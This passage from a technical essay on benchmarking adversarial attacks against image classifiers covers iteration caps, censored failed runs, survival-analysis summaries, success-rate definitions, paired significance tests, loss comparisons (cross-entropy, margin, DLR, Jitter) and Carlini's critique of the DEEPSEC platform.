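The Carlini-Wagner attack is known for being slow, more because of its search for the constant c than because of its margin loss. In Carlini and Wagner's own tests, the search multiplied the number of iterations by up to 20. In the equal-perturbation run of Ozbulak and colleagues, the margin loss took only 1.7 times as many iterations as cross-entropy.

Sharma and Chen ran the Carlini-Wagner attack for 1,000 iterations at each of nine values of c, or up to 9,000 iterations per image. They ran PGD for 40 iterations at each of ten distance budgets, or 400 in total, which is less than a twentieth of that maximum.

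Restarts can use up a cap in the same way. One library's version of Auto-PGD used five random starts by default instead of one. In AttackBench's L1 tests on CIFAR-10, that version scored 26%, compared with 90.9% for the original program. Cinà and colleagues attribute the gap to the restarts, which used up the passes before the attack could try smaller distance budgets.

AttackBench's own search also shortens the runs of fixed-budget attacks. It tries ten distance budgets per image, doubling or halving the budget until it has one that succeeds and one that fails, then narrowing the gap between them. At two passes per iteration, the cap of 2,000 passes allows 1,000 iterations in total, or about 100 per budget. A loss that needs 300 iterations to start making progress would therefore fail at every budget.

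### Choosing the cap

A short cap favours a loss that starts fast. Suppose that two losses have succeeded on the following shares of images by various iterations.

| Cap | Fast-starting loss | Slow-starting loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 10% |
| 50 | 60% | 48% |
| 100 | 62% | 75% |
| 400 | 62% | 90% |
| 800 | 62% | 90% |

A study with a cap of 50 iterations would recommend the fast-starting loss, and one with a cap of 100 would recommend the other loss, even though both would have measured correctly.

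A low cap on iterations helps cross-entropy in a comparison with the logit loss when the attack is targeted, because the cross-entropy gradient starts strong, but it hurts cross-entropy in an untargeted attack with raw gradients, where that gradient starts weak.

The cap should be high enough that success has levelled off for every loss in the comparison. This can be checked by doubling the cap until the extra iterations add very few successes. In the table, doubling from 400 to 800 adds none. Stopping at 100, because the fast-starting loss had levelled off, would have cut off the other loss while it was still gaining successes. A flat curve shows that a slightly different cap would not have changed the result, though it doesn't prove that no more images would be misclassified with further iterations.

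The right run length depends on the task. In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested attacks that can query a classifier but cannot see its gradients. They capped untargeted attacks at 10,000 queries and targeted ones at 100,000, because most of the targeted attacks would have produced no adversarial examples under the lower cap.

They also plotted success against iterations for transfer attacks, which build a perturbation on one model and try it on others. Most of these attacks levelled off at about 50 iterations, but several that use momentum did best at 10 and then got worse. A comparison would therefore favour these momentum attacks if it stopped at 10 iterations and their rivals if it stopped at 50. Reducing the step size or regularly resetting the momentum raised success at 50 iterations to about its level at 10 or higher, so the settings caused at least part of the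 decline.

Success can fall in these plots because a transfer attack doesn't test the other models during the run and has to return the image from its last iteration. An attack with full access can test the image at every iteration and keep the first success, so its success rate by iteration n can't fall as n grows. If a published curve for such an attack falls, the program is probably testing only the last image.

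With a constant step size, one long run also gives the results for every shorter cap. With a schedule that depends on the planned length, such as the cosine schedule or Auto-PGD's checkpoints, each cap needs its own run. In either case, a plot of success against iterations is more useful than a single number because it shows where the curves for two losses cross.

### What an unfinished run reveals

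If the classifier still labels an image correctly when the run stops at iteration 100, T is greater than 100. It might be 101, or the attack might never succeed. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored, as when a patient is still alive at the end of a medical study. An unfinished run has no known value of T to average, but leaving it out discards the information that T is greater than 100.

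Suppose the cap is 100 iterations and there are 100 images. Loss A succeeds on 60 of them, each at iteration 20. Loss B succeeds on the same 60 at iteration 20 and on 35 more at iteration 80. B is as fast as A on every image where A succeeds, and it succeeds on more images. The table shows how A and B compare under common averaging rules.

| Rule | Loss A | Loss B | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over successes | 20 | 42 | A |
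| Mean over successes, divided by success rate | 33 | 44 | A |
| Mean over images that both solve | 20 | 20 | Tie |
| Median over all images | 20 | 20 | Tie |
| Mean with failures entered at the cap | 52 | 45 | B |
| Mean with failures entered at ten times the cap | 412 | 90 | B |
| Total iterations per success | 87 | 47 | B |

A looks twice as fast as B in the mean over successes only because it failed on the 35 images for which B needed more iterations. Stopping every run at iteration 50 would lower B's mean from 42 to 20.

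Averages of this kind are common. Zheng and colleagues report the mean and median number of queries over successful attacks only, alongside the success rate, and say that a better attack should have a higher success rate and fewer queries. That criterion is safe when one attack is better on both measures. A and B are each better on one, so the averages don't show which is better overall.

Zheng and colleagues measure how hard a model is to attack by dividing the mean number of queries over successful runs by the success rate. *Benchmarking Feature-based Algorithm Selection Systems for Black-box Numerical Optimization* (2021) describes the same ratio, called SP1, and states its assumption that failed runs take as long on average as successful ones. With a cap, a failed run normally takes longer, because it uses every iteration allowed. The ratio therefore understates the effort needed with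 a loss that often fails, and A still has the lower ratio, at 33 against 44.

### Shared images and medians

One remedy is to compare the losses only on images that both solve. This removes the difference in difficulty between the two sets of successes and shows which loss needs fewer iterations when both work. In the example, they tie. But the comparison ignores the 35 images that only B solves, and it tends to keep the easier images. Adding a weak third loss would shrink the shared set further and could change the order of the first two. A study that uses this rule should therefore report how many images it excludes for each loss.

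If more than half of the runs succeed, the median over all images can be computed without assigning an iteration count to the failures, because unfinished runs go at the slow end of the list. The median is 20 for both A and B, because 60 of the 100 images are misclassified at iteration 20 under each. B's median would still be 20 if it succeeded on all 100.

*ParamILS* (2014), which describes a program for tuning the settings of other algorithms, reports this problem in preliminary experiments. Settings chosen by median runtime timed out on a large share of problems, though always on fewer than half. Choosing by the mean instead gave settings that performed well overall, with competitive medians.

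The median over successful runs alone can be very low even if the attack succeeds on only the easiest tenth of the images.

### Kaplan-Meier curves and restricted means

The Kaplan-Meier curve estimates the share of images still unsolved after each iteration, and it includes the unfinished runs. *Survival Analysis with Adversarial Regularization* (2023) describes the data it needs: for each case, a time and a mark that shows whether the event happened. For an attack, these are the iteration at which the run ended and whether it ended in success. If dₖ images succeed at iteration k and rₖ runs were still going just before it, the estimated share unsolved after iteration n is

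U(n) = (1 − d₁/r₁) × (1 − d₂/r₂) × … × (1 − dₙ/rₙ)

When all unfinished runs stop at the same cap, this is the observed share of unsolved images, or one minus the success rate at each iteration. *IOHanalyzer* (2020), a tool for comparing optimisation algorithms, plots the equivalent share of runs that have reached a target.

The formula becomes useful when runs stop at different points, perhaps because a computing job ran out of time. Suppose an attack runs on ten images. Four runs succeed at iteration 20, two stop unfinished at 50, two succeed at 80, and two reach the cap of 100. After iteration 20, the unsolved share is 0.6. Four runs are still going just before iteration 80, when half of them succeed, so the unsolved share falls to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The estimated success rate by iteration 100 is therefore 70%. Counting the two interrupted runs as failures would give 60%, and leaving them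 out would give 75%.

The estimate assumes that the interrupted runs would have continued like the others. This is reasonable if the computer stopped at a random moment, but not if the attack stops itself when it no longer makes progress, as the Carlini-Wagner attack does. Those runs are probably the least likely to succeed, so the curve overestimates success. The assumption may also fail for runs that end because of a fault in the program.

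A restricted mean summarizes the curve in one number. It is the average of T with every value above a chosen limit replaced by the limit, and it equals the area under the curve up to that limit. With a limit of 100, it is 52 for A and 45 for B, the same as entering failures at the cap. This is the average number of iterations the attack runs per image if it stops at success or at 100. The average time to misclassification must be longer than this whenever some runs are unfinished. The restricted mean also depends on the limit. With a limit of 50, it is 32 for both losses, because B's later successes happen after iteration 50.

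Some survival models assume a particular shape for the survival curve. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) fitted several kinds of survival model to measure how language models hold up under adversarial attack. Those that assumed a Weibull or log-logistic shape were best at predicting which of two cases would fail first. They scored 0.874, where 1 is a perfect ordering, compared with 0.845 for a random survival forest, which assumes no shape.

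Such models can extend a curve past the cap, but this is risky for image attacks with a distance budget. In the usual Weibull and log-logistic models, the share of unsolved cases eventually falls to zero, but an image with no adversarial example within the budget stays unsolved however long the attack runs.

### Penalties for failed runs

Researchers who compare solvers for hard computing problems often enter a failed run as a multiple of the cap. *ParamILS* calls the result penalised average runtime:

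PAR = (total iterations of successful runs + p × cap × number of failures) / number of runs

With p = 1, this is the mean with failures entered at the cap. A common choice is p = 10, known as PAR10, which gives 412 for A and 90 for B. These would be the true means if every unfinished run succeeded at exactly iteration 1,000, which is unrealistic. The penalty is a choice about how much worse to count a failure than a slow success.

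The value x entered for each failure doesn't affect the ranking of A and B. Their means are 12 + 0.4x and 40 + 0.05x, so B has the lower mean whenever x is above 80, and x should be at least 100 because every failure lasted 100 iterations.

The value entered for failures can decide other comparisons. Suppose that, with the same cap, loss C succeeds on 90 images at iteration 10 and loss D on 95 images at iteration 60. With failures entered at the cap, the means are 19 for C and 62 for D. PAR10 gives 109 for C and 107 for D, so D leads slightly even though it takes six times as many iterations on the images it solves. The order changes at x = 960. Reporting this break-even value lets readers judge whether they accept the penalty that D's lead requires.

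*Run2Survive* (2020), which applies survival analysis to choosing between solvers, describes the same conflict, in which one solver can have a shorter expected runtime than another and still be more likely to time out. The paper's method chooses a solver by whatever score the user cares about, such as expected PAR10.

Penalised averages also vary greatly from one set of problems to another. *Algorithm Selection on a Meta Level* (2021) therefore rescales PAR10 so that an ideal choice of algorithm for each problem scores 0 and the best single algorithm scores 1. Raw PAR10 scores for an undefended classifier and an adversarially trained one are similarly hard to compare, and the classifier that is harder to attack would dominate their average.

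### Expected running time

Total iterations divided by the number of successes has an interpretation of its own. Imagine an attack that starts again from a new random point whenever it reaches the cap. If each run succeeds with probability s, the attack goes through (1 − s)/s failed runs on average before a success. Its expected running time (ERT) is therefore

ERT = mean iterations of a successful run + ((1 − s)/s) × mean iterations of a failed run

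For A, this is 20 + (0.4/0.6) × 100, or about 87. For B, it is 42 + (0.05/0.95) × 100, or about 47. *Greedy Restart Schedules* (2025) writes ERT more briefly as average running time divided by success rate. This gives the same result if the average covers all runs, failed runs included. If it covers only successful runs, the formula is SP1, which puts A ahead.

ERT needs no arbitrary penalty, but it depends heavily on when failed runs stop, so it doesn't measure the loss alone. If both attacks stopped at iteration 20, each would use 2,000 iterations on the 100 images and succeed on 60, for an ERT of 33. A's ERT of 87 is partly due to 80 wasted iterations in each failed run, which a better stopping rule would have saved.

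The larger problem is the assumption that restarting a failed run will eventually succeed. Hansen and colleagues treat runs on different versions of a test function as repetitions of one problem, and they note that the result is harder to interpret if the versions differ in difficulty. Images differ a great deal in difficulty. If A failed on 40 images because of unlucky starting points, new starts would eventually solve them. If it failed because of the images themselves, restarting will never help. The expected time is then 20 for the images A can solve and infinite for the rest, so 87 is not the expected time for any image in the set.

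The images seem to be the more likely cause, since restarting PGD barely lowered robust accuracy in Doldo and colleagues' tests. It is better to run the attack with each loss from several random starting points on every image and calculate a separate ERT for each image.

An image with no success has an infinite ERT. Studies of optimisers usually replace it with a large penalty, but the size of the penalty is an arbitrary choice of the kind ERT had avoided. The images that need the most iterations also dominate an average over images. *Greedy Restart Schedules* therefore takes logarithms before averaging, so that a halving from 1,000 to 500 counts the same as one from 10 to 5.

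### Mean distance over successes

An average distance that leaves out failures has the same flaw as an average T. Sharma and Chen compared the Carlini-Wagner attack with EAD, an extension that also penalises the L1 distance. They built perturbations on undefended MNIST networks and tested whether those perturbations also fooled an adversarially trained network. These are their results for targeted attacks on 1,000 images, with distances averaged over successes.

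| Required lead κ | Carlini-Wagner: success | Carlini-Wagner: mean L2 | EAD: success | EAD: mean L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1% | 2.48 | 27.4% | 3.21 |
| 30 | 69.4% | 4.86 | 85.8% | 5.18 |
| 50 | 92.9% | 8.04 | 98.5% | 7.71 |

The Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 10 has the lowest mean distance in the table, 2.48, but that mean covers only the 11 or so images, out of 1,000, on which the attack succeeded. Some of the increase from 2.48 to 8.04 occurs because a larger κ requires a larger perturbation. Some may occur because harder images enter the average as the success rate rises. Readers can't separate the two effects from the published means alone.

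The break-even calculation also applies at κ = 10, where EAD has the larger mean over successes. If each failure counts as a distance x, the overall means are 0.03 + 0.989x for Carlini-Wagner and 0.88 + 0.726x for EAD. EAD has the lower overall mean for any x above 3.2, which is about the average distance of its own successes. The failures are probably the harder images, so x is probably larger than that, and Carlini-Wagner's lead in the published means is not very meaningful.

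In other cases the failures hardly affect the comparison. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues report a mean L2 distance of 2.00 for L-BFGS, which succeeded on 95.8% of images, and 3.03 for one Carlini-Wagner setting, which succeeded on all of them. Including the L-BFGS failures would reverse that order only if their average distance were above about 26.5, more than thirteen times the average for its successes.

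How to record a failed run depends on the attack. If a fixed-budget attack fails at a distance budget of ε, it needs a distance above ε on that image, so its distance is censored at ε, just as T is censored at the cap. A minimum-norm attack that finds no adversarial example gives no such lower bound. Recording its distance as infinite makes the mean infinite too, but the median is still usable if the attack succeeds on more than half of the images.

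## Success rate: when an attack counts as successful

Iteration counts, average distances and success rates all depend on which runs a study counts as successes. A wrong label is only part of the test. For an image that the classifier labels correctly before the attack, a full success test has up to five conditions:

1. The attacked image gets a wrong label or, in a targeted attack, the chosen label.
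2. Every pixel value lies between 0 and 1.
3. The image is within the distance budget, measured from the original.
4. The image still gets that label after the researcher saves it, loads it and runs it through the classifier again.
5. If the study requires confidence, the wrong class leads by a minimum amount.

Suppose an untargeted attack runs on 90 images, and a researcher adds the conditions one at a time.

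| Condition added | Images that pass | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label during the attack | 78 | 87% |
| Valid pixels | 75 | 83% |
| Within the distance budget | 66 | 73% |
| Wrong label after saving | 60 | 67% |
| Wrong class leads by a set amount | 36 | 40% |

Two papers could correctly report success rates of 87% and 40% for this attack if they defined success differently. The rate might be even lower if only one particular wrong label counted as a success.

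A stricter test can also lower the success rate of one loss more than another's. In a targeted attack with κ = 0, the margin loss leaves its images close to the decision boundary, where rounding can easily undo the attack. Almost none of these images would pass a test that requires a clear lead. The logit loss keeps raising the target logit, so fewer of its images would fail. A researcher who wants confident mistakes should set κ to the required lead before the run rather than filter the results afterwards.

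The distance should also be checked after the image is saved. Under L2, many small rounding errors can add up and push the image over the limit. With an L∞ budget of 8 brightness levels, rounding can't take a pixel outside the budget if the original's levels are whole numbers.

### Three rates from one result

Suppose that a test set has 100 images, the classifier labels 90 of them correctly, and the attack flips 60 of those 90.

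| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60 / 90 | 67% |
| Robust accuracy | 30 / 100 | 30% |
| Error under attack | (10 + 60) / 100 | 70% |

The 10 images that were wrong from the start count as errors, but not as successes of the attack. The rates are related by

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate)

where clean accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly without an attack.

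All three measures rank two losses in the same order on a single classifier, but their averages over several classifiers may rank them differently. The next example uses two classifiers, with 100 images for each.

| | Loss A | Loss B |
|---|---|---|
| Images flipped, classifier with 90 correct | 45 | 38 |
| Images flipped, classifier with 60 correct | 24 | 30 |
| Average robust accuracy | 40.5% | 41.0% |
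| Average success rate | 45.0% | 46.1% |

Loss A is stronger when measured by robust accuracy, but loss B is stronger when measured by success rate. Each image flipped on the less accurate classifier adds more to the success rate, because that classifier labels fewer images correctly before the attack. A study that averages over models should specify which rate it averages and preferably report the results for each model.

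The success rate of a targeted attack also depends on whether the denominator is the number of images or the number of pairs of image and target class. Each CIFAR-10 image has nine wrong classes, so 100 images give 900 pairs. If an attack succeeds on 300 pairs, its rate per pair is 33%, but the share of images with at least one successful target could be anywhere from 34% to 100%, depending on how the successes are spread across images.

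### Replacing targets that fail

Some studies pick a new target class when the first one fails. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) aimed each attack at a random wrong class. If the attack didn't succeed within 50 iterations, they picked another class and attacked the same image again, up to five times.

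This was sensible for their purpose, which was to produce many adversarial examples and study the images behind them. In a comparison of losses, it would hide most of the difference. Suppose one loss succeeds on 60% of random targets and another on 80%. If the five targets were independent and equally hard, the rates after five draws would be

1 − 0.4⁵ = 99.0% and 1 − 0.2⁵ = 99.97%

Redrawing the target after a failed attack can shrink a gap of 20 percentage points between two losses' success rates to one point. It also gives the weaker loss easier targets on average, so its distances and iteration counts would look better than they should. The fair procedure is to draw one list of targets in advance, use it for every loss, and keep the failures in the results.

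### Mistakes between near-identical classes

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of which are hard to tell apart, including 130 kinds of dog and related animals. An untargeted attack that changes the prediction from one brown dog breed to another counts as a full success. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) measured how common such mistakes are.

They used the adversarial examples from the study of source images. These examples were made with PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack on seven networks. They looked at which wrong labels the examples got when they transferred to another network. In 71.1% of the 289,244 successful transfers, the wrong label was among the top five classes that network had predicted for the original image, and in 59.6% it was among the top three.

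They also grouped the classes by meaning and counted how many of the wrong labels fell in the original image's group. The last column of the table gives the share that would fall in that group if all 999 wrong classes were equally likely.

| Original image | Classes in group | Stayed in group | Equal chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canine | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Bird | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Feline | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
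| Crustacean | 9 | 46.9% | 0.8% |

If an attack counted as successful only when the predicted class fell outside the original class's group, only about 15% of the transfers from canine images would count. Ozbulak and colleagues argue that many untargeted successes on ImageNet are plausible misclassifications, and question whether confusing two dog breeds should count as much as misreading a road sign.

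These figures describe transfer, where the attacker has no control over which mistake the second network makes. The original attacks targeted random classes, but the second network's mistakes were mostly classes similar to the correct one. An untargeted attack with full access probably often ends in a similar class too, because the class with the second-highest score is usually the easiest to reach, but the study did not measure this.

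Researchers comparing losses should decide beforehand which mistakes count as successes. If only distant classes count, the attack should aim for them. Discarding cases where an untargeted attack changed one dog breed to another would be unfair, because the attack stopped at the first wrong label instead of continuing toward a distant class.

The same pattern appears on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, attacked defended networks with full access to them, using Auto-PGD and the DLR loss. On average, the networks labelled 243 of the 1,000 cat images as dogs and 243 of the 1,000 dog images as cats. The most common wrong label for planes was ship, a class whose images tend to have similar backgrounds.

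### Which images the attack starts from

The starting images also affect the success rate. Ozbulak and colleagues studied this effect using the 19,025 ImageNet validation images that all seven networks classified correctly, about 38% of the set. They drew 10,000 random samples of 1,000 images each and compared the attack results. Between the lowest and highest samples, transfer success differed by up to 12.5 percentage points, average L2 distance by up to 1.01 and average L∞ distance by up to 0.03.

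The 12.5 points sound alarming, but chance alone would produce a range of about that size. If an attack succeeds on half of a large pool, its success rate on 1,000 random images has a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 1.6 percentage points

Among 10,000 samples, the highest and lowest should be about 7.7 standard deviations, or 12 points, apart. Two samples picked at random would be within about 4.4 points of each other 95% of the time. Most published differences between the margin and DLR losses are smaller than that.

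A biased selection of images can distort a success rate more than chance does. Ozbulak and colleagues applied random noise and contrast changes under the same L∞ limit as the attacks, and the predicted label of 9,615 of the 19,025 images changed on at least one network. Attacks on these fragile images transferred far more often than attacks on the rest. Softmax probabilities could partly identify the fragile images in advance. The closer the second-highest probability was to the highest, the more often PGD's perturbations transferred (correlation 0.58) and the smaller the L2 distance they needed (correlation −0.64).

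Dropping the images at both extremes of this ratio narrowed the range of transfer success rates across samples from 12.5 to 7.6 points. It also makes the sample less typical of the dataset, so a study that does this should publish its list of images.

The mix of classes also affects the success rate. Canines made up 13% of the source images but 18% of the successful transfers. In Schwinn and colleagues' attacks on CIFAR-10, 77% of car images were still classified correctly, compared with 27% of cat images. A sample with extra cats would make any loss look stronger.

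Schwinn and colleagues also counted how many of the 17 most robust networks misclassified each of the 10,000 test images under attack. All 17 classified 3,319 images correctly and misclassified 2,471, and they disagreed on the remaining 4,210. Similarly, when two losses are compared on one network, images on which both attacks succeed or both fail don't help to show which loss is stronger.

### Testing both losses on the same images

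Testing two losses on the same images removes most of the sampling noise that separate random samples would add to the difference in their success rates. It also lets the researcher examine the images on which one loss succeeds and the other fails.

Suppose loss A succeeds on 615 of 1,000 images and loss B on 600. The totals fit many different patterns, including these two.

| | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 |
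|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 600 | 500 |
| Only A succeeds | 15 | 115 |
| Only B succeeds | 0 | 100 |
| Neither succeeds | 385 | 285 |

McNemar's test ignores the first and last rows. If the losses were equally strong, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour A or B, like the toss of a coin. In pattern 1, the chance of 15 disagreements all going the same way is

2 × (1/2)¹⁵ = 0.00006

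or about one in 16,000, which is strong evidence for A. In pattern 2, a split at least as uneven as 115 to 100 would occur by chance about 34% of the time. That is almost no evidence, although the success rates are the same as before.

The uncertainty of the gap itself differs just as much. If A and B stand for the two kinds of disagreement and n for the number of images, the standard error of the gap is

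√(A + B − (A − B)² / n) / n

The 95% range is 1.5 ± 0.8 percentage points in pattern 1 and 1.5 ± 2.9 in pattern 2. If the two losses had been tested on separate samples of 1,000 images, the range would be about 1.5 ± 4.3.

A gap of fewer than six images can't pass the test at the customary 5% level. In Mura and colleagues' tuning experiments, DLR fooled one network on four more of the 1,000 test images than the margin loss did. Even if those four were the only disagreements, two equally strong losses would produce a 4–0 split, in one direction or the other, 12.5% of the time.

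Readers can't run McNemar's test from two published success rates, because the test needs the number of images on which only one of the losses succeeds. A paper should therefore print the four counts or release the outcome for each image. The counts also show whether it is worth running both losses. B adds nothing to A in pattern 1, but in pattern 2 an attacker who tries both fools 715 images, 100 more than with A alone.

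The test shows only whether A beats B on this classifier with these settings, and the order may change on another classifier. With thousands of images, a difference can be statistically significant even when it is too small to matter.

### Restarts and seeds

Many attacks begin at a random point near the original image, so results can differ between runs. Researchers often run the attack from several starting points and count it as successful on that image if any run succeeds. Extra starts can raise the success rate but can't lower it, so a fair comparison uses the same number for both losses.

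The number of starts can also decide the ranking. Suppose loss A always succeeds on the same 60 of 100 images, while loss B succeeds on 80 images with probability 0.7 at each start. With one start, A has the higher expected success rate, at 60% against 56%. With two independent starts, B has the higher rate, at about 73% against 60%, if an attack counts as successful when either start succeeds.

| Starts | Loss A | Loss B (expected) |
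|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 56 |
| 2 | 60 | 73 |
| 5 | 60 | 80 |

Loss A has the higher success rate with one start but the lower rate with two or more. Both results are valid, so a study should report both the average rate for a single start and the rate for the best of all starts. It should also test whether loss A would succeed more often with one longer run that uses the same total computing time.

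Extra starts often make little difference on defended networks. Schwinn and colleagues increased Auto-PGD with the DLR loss from one run of 100 iterations to five runs of 200 iterations each, which is ten times the computation. Robust accuracy fell by at most 1.1 percentage points on 18 of 19 networks and by 8.9 points on the other. Doldo and colleagues also found that restarting PGD made little difference. Attacks with more built-in randomness may gain more from restarts.

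The researcher should use the same random seed for loss A and loss B, so that both start from the same points on the same images, and should repeat the comparison with several seeds. Running five seeds on 1,000 images does not produce 5,000 independent results, so it would be wrong to pool all the disagreements in one McNemar test. One sound alternative is to average each loss's outcomes over the seeds for each image, then compare those averages across images.

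### Cross-entropy, margin and DLR at a fixed budget

Most published rankings by success rate use untargeted attacks on defended CIFAR-10 networks with an L∞ budget of 8/255. In Croce and Hein's 2020 tests, cross-entropy was clearly weaker on average than the margin and DLR losses, and DLR narrowly beat the margin loss under Auto-PGD.

Schwinn and colleagues ran the same attack for 100 iterations on 19 networks from 2021 or earlier, and added a fourth loss of their own, Jitter. These averages and counts come from their results for each network.

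| | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average robust accuracy, 19 networks | 54.7% | 52.1% | 51.1% | 49.2% |
| Average without one outlier | 54.8% | 52.3% | 52.7% | 51.5% |
| Networks where it was strongest of the first three | 4 | 12 | 3 | – |

DLR beats the margin loss on average only because of one network, a defence by Jin and Rinard, on which robust accuracy was 47.8% under the margin loss and 21.3% under DLR. The margin loss was stronger on most of the networks, and without that defence it has the lower average robust accuracy. Cross-entropy has a low average rank, but it was the strongest of the three on four networks, where it beat the margin loss by 0.1 to 1.0 points.

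Jitter had the lowest robust accuracy on all 19 networks. It is built in three steps. It first divides the logits by the largest absolute logit, multiplies them by 10 and applies softmax, so that a classifier's logit scale no longer matters. It then measures the Euclidean distance between these probabilities and the correct answer, which has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. Random noise, added to the probabilities at every iteration, pushes the search towards different wrong classes:

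Jitter = ‖softmax(10 · z / max|zᵢ|) + noise − correct answer‖₂

After its first success, the attack also divides the loss by the perturbation's size, which favours smaller perturbations that still succeed.

On the Jin and Rinard network, Auto-PGD with plain cross-entropy left an accuracy of 52.3%. Rescaling the logits lowered it to 18.3%, below DLR's 21.3%. Switching from cross-entropy to the Euclidean distance then lowered it to 18.1%, and adding the noise lowered it to 7.5%. So rescaling removed most of cross-entropy's weakness on this network.

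Cross-entropy may well have failed because it blends the wrong classes. This blending is strongest when all the probabilities are similar, and larger logits reduce it. Schwinn and colleagues suggest instead that the network's logits are so close to zero that the loss hardly changes between iterations. That is doubtful, because Auto-PGD checks only whether the loss has risen, not by how much.

The result of 19 out of 19 is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems. If Jitter were no better than its best rival and the networks were independent, the chance of it coming first every time would be well below one in 100,000. But the networks aren't independent, because they share training data, test images and often a design. Schwinn and colleagues also chose Jitter's noise level separately for each network, from five values tested on 100 images, while the other losses had nothing to tune. This added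 only about 1% to the running time, so it is a practical advantage of their attack, but it makes the comparison between losses less even.

Jitter's median lead over the next-best loss was also small, at 0.52 percentage points, or 52 images in 10,000. If Jitter succeeded on every image where the other loss did, plus 52 more, that lead would be overwhelming evidence on one network. If Jitter alone succeeded on 552 images and the other loss alone on 500, the evidence would be weak, because two equally strong losses would differ by at least this much about 11% of the time.

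It is still unclear whether the margin loss or the DLR loss works better. The two gave almost the same results in Robey and colleagues' tests, while DLR mostly did better in Mura and colleagues' experiments, often by tiny amounts. Doldo and colleagues (2025) and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) ran PGD with cross-entropy, so their results don't compare the two. For an untargeted L∞ attack on a defended CIFAR-10 network, there is good reason to try a loss other than cross-entropy, but little reason to prefer DLR to the margin loss before testing them.

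### The DEEPSEC dispute

A large comparison can still mislead if its success rates have different denominators. *DEEPSEC* (Ling, Ji and colleagues, 2019) presents a platform that implements many published attacks and defences and compares them on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Carlini (2019) argued in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* that the comparisons were unsound.

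One of his examples compares two attacks, LLC and ILLC, that target the class to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability. LLC takes a single step and ILLC takes many. The DEEPSEC tables list success rates of 39% for LLC and 16.3% for ILLC against a network with adversarial training, so the single-step attack looks much stronger.

The platform built each perturbation on an undefended network and tested it on the defended network only if it fooled the undefended one. LLC fooled the undefended network on 134 of 1,000 images, and ILLC on all 1,000. The two rates therefore represent about 52 of 134 images for LLC and 163 of 1,000 for ILLC.

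Dividing both counts by 1,000 would give 5% and 16%, but that still wouldn't show which attack succeeds more often, because LLC's results on the other 866 images are missing. LLC would catch up if the defended network misclassified 111 of them, or 13%. That could happen, because a defended network also makes mistakes on images that no attack has changed. The comparison requires results on either all 1,000 images for both attacks or the 134 images that LLC and ILLC share.

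Because of this design, the rates measure how well attacks transfer to the defended network, but the DEEPSEC paper presented them as results of attacks with full access to that network. A defence can block transferred perturbations and still fail against an attacker who uses the defended network's gradient.

Carlini also objects to averaging over attacks. A defence that resists nine weak attacks and always fails against a tenth would have an average robustness of 90%, but an attacker would use the tenth. DEEPSEC's averages also combined attacks under different norms (50% L∞, 45% L2 and 5% L0), although no real attacker would choose a method at random in those proportions.

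Faulty code and random variation made the rates even harder to interpret. DEEPSEC reported a 30.4% success rate for the fast gradient sign method on MNIST at an L∞ budget of 0.3, while Carlini's own version reached 66% on the same network. When he ran DEEPSEC's version 16 times, the success rate had a mean of 32.7% and a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. Drawing a new random sample of 1,000 images for each run would account for a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points, and the standard method has no random step. Carlini doesn't identify the cause. With this much variation, about a third of pairs of runs would differ by more than 9.6 points, but the DEEPSEC paper included no error bars.

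DEEPSEC tested L∞ budgets of up to 0.6, some of which were too large for success to mean much. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same solid grey, and the classifier can give that grey image only one label. On a balanced test set with ten classes, a perfect attack would therefore leave a robust accuracy of at most 10%, whatever the defence.

In a draft of the critique, Carlini adds that success rate is not very informative for an attack with no distance budget. Such an attack should eventually reach 100%, since it can, if necessary, turn the image into a picture of something else, so the useful measure is the distance it needs.

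A reply in a GitHub discussion that Carlini opened in 2019 defended DEEPSEC. It argued that adapting an attack to a particular defence depends on the attacker's skill and that nobody can prove a given adaptation is the best one. It added that users could run the platform's attacks directly on most defended networks by swapping the model file. Carlini answered that the two sides had "fundamental disagreements" about what a security evaluation is.

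The point about skill is fair, since the robust accuracy measured with any attack is only an upper limit on the true value. But running the existing attacks unchanged on each defended network doesn't require that skill, and according to the reply, the code already allowed it. The 866 missing images are a separate problem, which remains however one defines a security evaluation.

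## Failed runs: vanishing gradients, divergence and faulty code

If an attack leaves a classifier with a robust accuracy of 50%, it failed on half the images, possibly for different reasons. Some images may have no adversarial example within the distance budget. On others, the attack may have run out of iterations, followed a gradient that the computer had rounded to zero, or found a misclassified image but returned a different one. These faults affect some losses more than others, so a comparison has to tell these causes apart.

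| Cause | Trace in the run | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial image within the budget | The loss levels off although the gradient works | Try other losses and starting points; on very small networks, use a verification program |
| Cap reached too early | The loss was still improving at the end | Double the cap |
| Vanished gradient | The gradient is exactly zero and the image stops moving | Repeat in 64-bit numbers or with the margin loss |
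| Divergence | The loss swings or worsens, or a value becomes infinite or undefined | Halve the step size and check every value |
| Program error | Impossible results, such as robust accuracy that rises with the budget | Remove the distance budget, or use a second program |
| Success not returned | An earlier image in the run has a wrong label, but the returned image doesn't | Test the label at every iteration |

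Of the reasons an attack can fail on an image, only the absence of an adversarial example within the budget is a fact about the classifier, and a failed attack can't prove that absence. If any loss succeeds on the image within the budget, that success rules out this explanation and shows that every loss that failed there missed an existing adversarial example. A comparison of losses already includes the runs needed for this check.

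### Still improving at the cap

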